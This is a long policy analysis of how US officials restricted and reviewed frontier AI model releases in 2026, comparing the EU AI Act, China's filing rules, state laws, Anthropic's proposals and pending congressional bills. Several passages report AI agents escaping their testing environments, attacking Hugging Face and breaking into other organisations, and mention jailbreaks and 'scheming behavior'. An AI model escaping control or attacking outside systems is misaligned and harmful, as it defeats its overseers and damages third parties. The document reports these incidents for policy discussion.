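OpenAI judged that Sol was better at helping people find and fix security flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's risk threshold. But OpenAI acknowledged that the model could pose unforeseen dangers, especially when combined with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for releasing Sol in phases. OpenAI therefore gave two reasons for the same restriction, its own caution and the government's request, and Altman's post suggests that the request was decisive.

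On July 8, 12 days after the limited release, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration doesn't appear to have published what it learned in that time or the criteria Sol had to meet.

### Who chooses the customers

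Developers used to decide who got early access to their powerful models. Anthropic gave selected organisations its Mythos models through Project Glasswing to help them find security flaws in their own software, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), citing a CNBC report, says that by mid-July both companies needed government approval for their partner lists. The government exercised this control through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's two anonymous sources disagreed.

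The June order provided only for developers to "collaborate" with the government in choosing partners, which a developer could do by proposing names and listening to objections. CNBC's reporting and Altman's memo both suggest that a developer could not add a customer without permission, which would give the government a veto over its sales. Neither shows how often officials used it.

The government has a good reason to be involved, because a developer choosing its own partners would probably start with large customers and big software companies, and a rural hospital might wait a long time for access. The order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

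Outsiders cannot check whether the lists served that purpose, because OpenAI did not name its 20 or so customers at launch. The sizes of the lists are also hard to interpret. On the day Sol went to about 20 customers, the government partially lifted its controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 for more than 100 organisations. Anthropic had been running Glasswing for months and already had a long list of partners for officials to examine, which is a likelier explanation for the difference than favouritism. Favouritism towards Anthropic would be odd given how the administration had treated it.

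### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials briefed those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and some others. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

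The public could not read the agreed framework. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would get the details. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who spoke to reporters about the briefing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a covered model as one that is closed-source (the developer keeps the weights to itself), has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and the second phrase could cover much more than the cyber abilities that the June order told agencies to measure.

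Excluding open models is hard to justify on grounds of risk. Nobody can recall published weights, so a review before release matters more for an open model than for a hosted one. Perhaps officials thought that open models were not yet dangerous enough to need review, or that a voluntary American process would never reach the Chinese companies that publish many of the best ones. The exclusion also spares some American developers a burden that their closed competitors carry.

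Some developers that are spared the review still worry about it. Nolan reported that smaller and open-source laboratories fear customers will come to prefer models that look "government-approved". A hospital's lawyers might well prefer a model that the NSA has examined to one that nobody in government has, even if the unexamined model is too weak to be dangerous. Semafor pointed out that companies left out of the briefing would also face a complicated choice about whether to opt in, since they would not have seen the rules.

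Reviewed models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the review could set back a company that uses its newest model to build the next one, although it would also reduce the danger from powerful models running inside the company. But the June order called for protections against insider risk when the government accesses a model, so the limit may apply mainly to government employees.

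A White House official defended the secrecy by saying the government doesn't have to broadcast everything that is unclassified. The argument for keeping the test itself secret is better, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and avoid review. That argument doesn't apply to the definition of a covered model, the timetable or the names of the officials in charge. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stricter AI rules, said that a rulebook known only to the companies "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally wants lighter regulation, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

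By September, according to Stan, a coalition from the left and the right was asking for the framework to be published. Several senators had also written to the administration for information. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, when Conner also asked whether developers may share covered models with foreign governments. Nobody appears to have reported its publication since. Outsiders therefore know fairly well how the White House handled one model in June and July, before the framework existed, but almost nothing about how officials have applied the framework.

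### Google's Gemini 4 Argon

On September 30, Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google presented this as its own decision, and it is not publicly known whether officials had asked for it.

The government had the opportunity to ask Google privately to restrict Argon. Google had attended the August briefing, and a closed model that its maker calls its most powerful would probably count as state-of-the-art. But Google also had its own reasons to be careful, since a serious attack using its model would be a disaster for the company. Its announcement could have been the same either way, because a developer need not mention a private request, though OpenAI did. Without evidence of a request, it seems fairest to treat the restriction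 on Argon as voluntary and not as a case of government power.

It is unclear whether officials asked Google to hold Argon back. If they did, that would be some evidence that they treat the leading developers alike. If they didn't, Google's handling of Argon suggests that a cautious developer might have limited the release of a model like Sol anyway, in which case the government's request harmed OpenAI less than Altman implied.

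### CAISI's testers and their boss

The government was already testing frontier models before the June order. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024 to give the Commerce Department's testing office, now called CAISI, early access to their models. Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI joined them in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and Trump's AI plan.

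CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers sometimes hand over versions with weaker safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. This lets testers see what a model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards. Otherwise, they might spend weeks trying to bypass the safeguards themselves.

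*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that a properly equipped CAISI would need about $84 million a year. An office this small can examine a few models well, but it would struggle if several companies launched in the same month, and would have to decide whose model to test first.

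The office is also politically exposed because the commerce secretary, who can impose export controls on the models it tests, can dismiss its leaders at will. If Lutnick wanted to restrict a developer and CAISI's results didn't support him, he could replace the person in charge of producing them. Nobody has reported that he did this, but the possibility is one reason Rasser and others want Congress to make the office independent.

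CAISI's role in the new system is unclear. The June order doesn't name CAISI and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the institute that houses CAISI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported a fight inside the White House over who should review models. It also reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. Commerce had already deleted its web page announcing the May agreements and didn't explain why, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

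The pause matters more than the missing page because a government laboratory that tests several companies' models in the same way is one of the few places outsiders could get a fair comparison of them. In the Fable 5 dispute, outsiders had only Anthropic's own tests.

### Why requests are open to favouritism

A company treated unfairly through a government request has little to challenge in court. Judges can review an order, but OpenAI's decision to limit Sol's launch was formally its own business decision. A customer that officials kept off the list would be in an even weaker position, because it would have no contract for the new model and no refusal letter, and it might never learn that officials had considered it.

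Courts can restrain some informal pressure. In National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone's speech on the government's behalf. A developer could rely on that case if officials used access to its model to punish a critic. But it would have to show a threat and connect it to speech, and the case would not help a company that officials disfavoured because they preferred its competitor.

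The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the export controls on Anthropic now serve as an implicit threat against every developer. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation likewise concluded in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the June order had really created an involuntary approval system. The timing supports both arguments, since the White House made its request to OpenAI while Fable 5 was still offline and Altman could see what a refusal might lead to.

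No one has produced evidence that officials threatened OpenAI. Altman publicly called the request bad news and still got approval 12 days later. A company that seriously feared the government would probably have kept quiet. OpenAI may have decided that a short delay was worth accepting to stay on good terms with officials who would also review its next model. That is milder than coercion, but it still gives officials influence unrelated to any particular model's risk, because a developer that expects to need their goodwill repeatedly has a reason to please them in other matters.

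Approving customers extends that influence to companies that don't make AI. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while refusing the Democrats. It also imagines a president holding back one developer's model while a competitor his family has invested in goes ahead. Outsiders would have no way to notice either hypothetical case while the lists and the criteria stay secret.

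The loose definitions make favouritism easier. If "state-of-the-art" is undefined, an official can include one company's model and leave out a competitor's slightly weaker one, and each decision will look defensible. Because various officials share the review, a developer may not know whom to persuade. Rasser complains that outcomes can depend on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". His example is the Commerce Department's restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which followed a report from Amazon's chief executive to the treasury secretary.

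### The case for keeping review informal

Speed is the best argument for this kind of power. In May the James Madison Institute argued that developers could give CAISI access to models with major new abilities a few weeks before launch, so the government would have time to spot threats and coordinate a response without any new law. Sol's release went roughly that way. OpenAI showed officials the model, a small group used it first, and 12 days later the company had permission to sell it widely. Congress has not passed a law on frontier models since Mythos alarmed officials in April.

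Informal review is also easier to adjust. Officials can approve 20 customers, see what happens and then approve more, whereas a licensing statute might let them only approve or refuse a model. They can also raise the threshold for review as ordinary models improve, so that last year's frontier model no longer needs one. The burden falls on few companies, since Axios' sources expected many with less advanced systems to be exempt. Even the Center for American Progress, which considers the present arrangement dangerous, accepts that the government may sometimes need to act against a model and that the government's action on Mythos may have been legitimate.

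The James Madison Institute reasonably warns that officials would use a formal approval power for political ends, but the customer lists already give them a similar tool with fewer rules for its use.

Informal review is also not always easier on developers than a formal requirement. Rasser argues that a fixed 30-day review would run largely in parallel with the safety testing companies already do before a release, and that they could plan for it. OpenAI had no such certainty in June. It had prepared a public launch, learned of the request at most a few weeks before, and could tell its customers only that access would widen "in the coming weeks".

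The defence works much better for testing than for customer approval. CAISI tested models for two years under voluntary agreements, and an evaluator can report a dangerous flaw without deciding who may buy the product. Officials might still need to keep a powerful model from a particular buyer, such as a company with close ties to a foreign intelligence service. They could do this by objecting to individual customers and giving the developer a reason. That would be nearly as fast as approving every customer and would leave far fewer decisions to officials.

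## General laws that would let a government withdraw a model

The Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 and the White House's request about GPT-5.6 Sol each concerned a single company, partly because no American statute sets out when the government may stop a frontier model. The European Union has had such a power since August 2026, and China has screened public AI services before release since 2023. Anthropic and members of both parties in Congress have proposed American versions. All of these rules and proposals define in advance which developers they cover, but they differ widely in what has to go wrong before officials can act and in who decides.

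### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on everyone who sells a general-purpose AI model in the EU, and extra duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office.

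A case could begin with the scientific panel, independent experts whom the Commission selects. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a reasoned alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The office can then demand documents. Under Article 92, it can also test the model or appoint outside experts to do so if the documents don't show whether the developer has complied, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can then use Article 93 to ask the developer to meet its legal duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

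The Act calls these measures "requests", but Article 101 allows fines for ignoring them. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with an annual turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Article 94 gives developers the same procedural rights as manufacturers have under EU product-safety law. The Commission must state its grounds and, except in urgent cases, allow at least ten working days for a reply.

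The EU AI Act sets loose conditions for withdrawing a model. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 attaches no such condition to withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". EU law also requires the Commission to act proportionately, so the Court of Justice could strike down a withdrawal if a milder step would have worked. Still, developers can't tell from the Act what would get a model withdrawn.

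Enforcement began on schedule on August 2. Amendments postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), but the date for general-purpose models stayed the same. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions.

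In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and an Anthropic model had got into three other organisations. The AI Office asked both companies for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. By early December nobody appears to have reported a fine or restriction under these rules, so the withdrawal power remains untested.

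Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). This is presumably because the Act regulates models on the EU market, while both companies were running tests. Even if the Commission wins that argument, withdrawal would be of little use, because a model used only in-house isn't on sale.

The Act also leaves some room for unequal treatment, because a company can attract extra scrutiny by not signing a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI are among the companies that signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission has told companies that don't sign to expect more requests for information, which is defensible because officials know less about how those companies manage risk.

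### China's filing system

China's interim measures, in effect since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The company runs the required tests, and CAC officials check the results and test the service themselves. Officials can order corrections, suspend a service that doesn't comply, or have a foreign one blocked. Penalties come mostly from existing laws on cybersecurity and data.

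The rules apply to start-ups as well as large companies, because they depend on who can use the service, not on how much computing power went into training. They are mainly about content. The official testing standard lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", and requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions. A service can pass without anyone testing whether it could help with a serious cyberattack.

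The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is part of the executive and answers to the Communist Party leadership, so a company has little recourse if its filing stalls. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC was holding up an AI service from Apple and its Chinese partner Alibaba because of the trade war with the United States. If the report is right, officials used a general safety rule as leverage in a dispute unrelated to the product's safety, by delaying the service rather than refusing it.

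### Disclosure laws in California and New York

Neither of the main American state laws gives officials an express power to stop a release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, describe their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company that published an honest report describing a very dangerous model and then released the model might well have complied with the law.

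New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December, and the final version relies on disclosure, much as California's law does. It takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's legislature had passed a similar ban, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, and legislators then settled for transparency rules.

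According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint proposed writing these state laws into a national statute that would then override the states. It also proposed a stronger role for CAISI.

### Anthropic's framework and Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), which accompanied Amodei's June essay, proposes a stronger power. The power would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Developers would test their own models for the four dangers Amodei lists and hire at least one independent evaluator to review the results.

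A government agency could act in four situations: the developer hasn't published the required reports, its evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, the evaluator had too little time or access, or the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards working. The agency could seek fines that grow with the developer's worldwide revenue, or bar the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use. Anthropic offers several options for limiting the agency, including one that would require the agency to sue for every remedy.

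Three of the four grounds concern procedure, which officials can check without deciding how dangerous a model is, so these grounds are hard to misuse for political reasons. But a company with a harmless model could be barred from launching it because of a late report. And if an evaluator misses a danger, the agency may have no ground to act, because one of Anthropic's options would forbid the agency from relying on its own view of the risk. If that option had been law in June, Amazon's report about Fable 5 would not have been enough to block the model unless Anthropic or its evaluator had agreed that the risk was significant.

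By November Amodei was asking for more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offered "an early outline" of legislation based on five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarised:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
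- Government agencies, or private testers whom they license, would test every frontier model, and the government could block both releases and internal training or use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would stop AI systems from improving their successors without human involvement.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

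The largest change is the power to block internal training and use. Under Anthropic's June framework, developers would report on risks from models they used internally, but the remedies targeted released models. The new version would address much of Toner's objection that barriers to release don't protect anyone from what happens inside a company.

The speed limit would require a developer to wait before using a significantly stronger new model to build the next one. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own. Even if the wait were the same for everyone, the company with the strongest model would lose the most, while a rival a few months behind could keep using its older models and catch up a little.

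Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He would keep developers liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had followed the new rules. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes both passages. The main House bill takes a different position on state law.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4. The 269-page draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It also incorporated several other bills, on subjects from workforce training to the energy efficiency of data centres, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI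 Act* (2026).

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which is about a quarter as long as the draft and deals only with frontier models. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, a Democrat who supported both the draft and the bill, described the bill as the result of comments on the draft. The bill therefore succeeds the draft's safety provisions, and is the version formally before Congress.

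The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts developers into three tiers. A frontier developer is any organisation that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It is "large" if, over the past three years, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It is "very large" above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a model. Large ones must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit, and very large ones must hire a licensed private verifier.

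The verifier judges whether the company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its risk of catastrophe. A new under secretary of commerce would license the verifiers. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this approach to writing technical standards into law because verifiers can change their methods as models change. Each verifier proposes its own tests when it applies for a licence, and each developer hires its own verifier, so two rivals with equally dangerous models could face tests of quite different difficulty under the same law.

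Only the Secretary of Commerce can stop a model, whatever the verifier concludes. The Secretary may suspend or restrict any frontier developer's work on a model, or the model's release or internal use, if that activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

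A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without hearing from a verifier. The Secretary needs a technical assessment only for a final order, and only if the department has published methods that apply. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with a new finding each time. An order can be narrow, such as one that bars certain users or applies only until the developer adds a particular safeguard.

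The fine for violating an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. The prison term may matter more than the fine, because a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day and could pay $10 million a day while it kept selling.

In the dispute over Fable 5, the bill would have required Lutnick to connect the jailbreak to a possible disaster. That would have been difficult on Anthropic's account, which described a few minor vulnerabilities, but perhaps possible on Sacks's, which described a working cyber weapon. The bill would also have weakened Anthropic's defence that other models could write the same attack code, because it excludes information that people can find elsewhere in similar form, but not if their only other source is another AI model. Anthropic could still have argued that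 rival products make such help "publicly available", because the bill covers help with weapons only when it is not publicly available.

The bill would leave the decision on a short ban almost entirely to the Secretary. Lutnick kept Fable 5 off the market for 18 days, and one provisional order could easily cover that period. The bill bars courts from reviewing provisional orders except on certain constitutional claims. A developer could ask the department for a hearing, but the department would have 30 days to decide.

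The FRONTIER Act would also replace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The bill would bar states from requiring certification or similar approval for catastrophic risks before a release. If a Secretary of Commerce spared a dangerous model for political reasons, no state could use its own approval system to block it.

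### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut off their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

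The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Defying an emergency shutdown order would cost a company up to $20 million a day. The trigger for such an order is a developer losing control of a model, or a model doing something unintended that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*.

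This trigger leaves officials less room to speculate than a forecast of catastrophe would, because something must already have happened. But the government would usually act after people had been hurt. The Fable 5 jailbreak probably wouldn't have qualified, since nobody reported a loss of control or any damage.

The sponsors had other cases in mind. *AI models are escaping their cages*, an August article from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, cited the OpenAI models that had attacked Hugging Face and gone unchecked on the internet for four days. A shutdown order makes more sense in such a case than in a dispute over safeguards, because the developer may have no time to fix the problem. But a kill switch can't stop copies run from published weights, and a developer that gives its model away may earn too little to fall under the bill.

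An older Senate proposal would require government testing before release. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that the Energy Department test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part in the tests but would not have to pass them, and any that released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* lists the dangers to be studied, which include "scheming behavior" and serious harm to civil liberties and competition as well as weapons and loss of control. Competition is an odd subject for a safety test, and including it would give officials a reason to scrutinise whichever company was ahead.

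### Where the American bills stand

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and no vote appears to have been reported since. Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass shutdown powers before the end of the year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The current Congress ends on January 3, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that had not passed by then.

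Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, has called AI a top priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever Congress enacted. Democrats are well short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans might cooperate, having seen the consequences of doing nothing.

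A veto seems likely but not certain. Republicans helped write both House bills, and according to Amodei, the White House has already endorsed steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would give Trump's own commerce secretary a much firmer legal basis than Lutnick had in June. But it would make its emergency orders the only way for the executive branch to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. The administration may see no reason to give up some of its freedom to improvise while companies comply with its requests. Democrats may hesitate to give this administration a blocking power, and some may prefer an independent review agency like the one Rasser has proposed.

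### What a general rule secures, and how a threshold can undo it

A general rule makes it harder for officials to punish one company. If they stretch the definition of catastrophic risk to catch a developer they dislike, the same definition will cover its rivals, including any that officials want to protect. Those rivals then have a reason to object, which they lacked when Lutnick's letter named only Anthropic. A company that thinks it has been treated unfairly can also cite a common standard.

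A general law does much less to prevent officials from sparing a company they favour. Under the AI Act the Commission "may" ask for a withdrawal, and under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary "may" issue an order. If a verifier reported an imminent catastrophe at a favoured company, the Secretary would have to consider the report but could then do nothing. The bill requires written reasons for issuing an order but not for deciding against one.

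A general law also does little good if officials can still use older powers aimed at single companies. The FRONTIER Act's exclusive-means clause is meant to prevent this, but it applies only when officials act at least substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A future secretary could cite the same export-control provisions as Lutnick and say that the danger was serious but not imminent. A court would then have to decide whether that was the real reason.

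The threshold legislators choose can also favour some developers. While the EU was negotiating the AI Act in late 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models underlying AI products, and the French developer Mistral lobbied against them too. Negotiators kept the rules but reserved the strictest for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission said at the time that this covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The threshold was neutral on its face, and there was a sensible argument that the largest models were the most dangerous, but in practice it covered two American companies and no European one. As training budgets have grown, many more models have passed the threshold, so any advantage it gave European developers has probably faded.

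Small differences in wording can decide which companies a law reaches. Three invented companies illustrate this:

| Company | EU AI Act (systemic-risk rules) | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up that has spent $12 billion in three years on a model of 3 × 10²⁶ operations and sold nothing | Doubtful, with nothing on the market | Covered | Emergency orders, but no licensed verifier | Not covered |
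| An efficient company with $800 million in yearly AI revenue and a model of 2 × 10²⁵ operations | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| A company that publishes the weights of a model of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, earns $40 million a year and spends $600 million | Covered | Not covered | Emergency orders and a yearly audit, but no licensed verifier | Not covered |

The start-up escapes much of the FRONTIER Act because the bill requires both high revenue and high spending, whereas Anthropic's framework requires only one of them. A lobbyist who wanted to spare a well-funded laboratory with no product would only have to defend the requirement to meet both thresholds. The bill also counts affiliates' revenue, whatever they sell. A car manufacturer that trained a frontier model could therefore meet the revenue threshold through car sales, while an independent laboratory with an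 identical model did not.

The computing power used in training is an imperfect measure of a model's danger, and it becomes less reliable as training grows more efficient. By outside estimates, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3, which rivalled leading American models in late 2024. That is less than a third of the EU's threshold and about 3 per cent of the FRONTIER Act's. A law with a fixed computing threshold may increasingly miss dangerous models from efficient developers while burdening less efficient ones.

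Legislators can deal with this by letting officials adjust the threshold, but officials could then adjust it for particular companies. The EU lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its number of users, which would catch an efficient model but would also let the Commission single out a particular developer's model. The AI Kill Switch Act would require officials to update its definitions every year. The FRONTIER Act allows officials only to raise its thresholds, after public comment and with at least 180 days' notice. This would prevent them from lowering a threshold to catch a small company that criticises the government, but they could still raise one to exempt a favoured company just above it. Officials raising a threshold must consider the effect on the developers the bill covers, which gives each of those developers an opportunity to ask for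 an increase.

Uniform penalties can also burden companies unequally. The Kill Switch Act's penalty of $20 million a day is about 15 per cent of daily revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, but nearly 15 times daily revenue for one that just meets the bill's $500 million threshold. The larger company could afford to defy an order while it fought the government in court, whereas the smaller one would have to obey at once, even if it had the better case. The EU's percentage-based maximum avoids most of this difference, and Anthropic's proposal to tie fines to worldwide revenue would too.

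## How to tell a safety restriction from favouritism

Until Congress passes one of these bills, a developer that thinks officials have singled it out must rely on legal tests that judges developed in disputes over other subjects, such as seat belts and water pipes. It can bring four main kinds of claim, each requiring different proof. All are harder to win when the government cites national security, so outsiders also need signs of favouritism they can check without going to court.

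### Four legal claims

A company can challenge a decision as "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act without proving a bad motive. In Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983), the Supreme Court required agencies to examine the relevant evidence and connect it rationally to their decision. The Reagan administration lost that case because it had dropped a rule on automatic seat belts and airbags without considering whether to require airbags alone. Agencies must also treat similar cases alike or give a good reason for the difference. Under this test, Commerce would have to explain why it banned Fable 5 but left GPT-5.5 on sale if both could write the same attack code.

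Judges usually accept the reason an agency gives, but they can reject a false one. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce voting rights. Internal records showed that he had wanted the question well before anyone offered that reason. In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the Supreme Court called his explanation contrived. A developer that suspected favouritism would want internal records like these. But because section 4821 exempts export controls from this kind of judicial review, Anthropic could not have used the APA to demand them in June.

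A company can also claim that the government denied it equal protection as a "class of one". In Village of Willowbrook v. Olech (2000), an Illinois village demanded access to a 33-foot strip of Grace Olech's land before it would connect her home to the water supply. It had asked other owners for only 15 feet, and she suspected revenge for an earlier lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled that she could sue. She had to prove that the village had intentionally treated her differently from people in the same position, with no rational basis, but she didn't have to prove that it had acted out of revenge.

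Olech had an ideal comparator, since a water pipe needs much the same access whoever's house it serves. Frontier models differ in many ways, and judges often want a comparator to be nearly identical. Government lawyers can also defend the difference in treatment with a reason that officials never considered at the time. In Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture (2008), the Court also said that this kind of claim is poorly suited to decisions that require individual judgement. A traffic officer who can't stop every speeding driver may stop one, and that driver can't complain that the others weren't stopped. Commerce could defend its treatment of Fable 5 in the same way.

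Retaliation claims require proof of motive. The company must show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that officials responded harshly enough to discourage such speech, and that the speech was a substantial reason for their response. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted anyway. Comparing the company with its rivals can help show motive. If the company lost its contract after publicly criticising the terms, while a rival that quietly refused the same terms kept its contract, the criticism probably made the difference.

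Officials sometimes punish a speaker by pressuring a third party. In National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that New York's insurance regulator had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed. Judges consider the official's tone and power over the listener, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. A developer could bring a similar claim if its cloud provider dropped it after a regulator called the provider about the developer's public statements.

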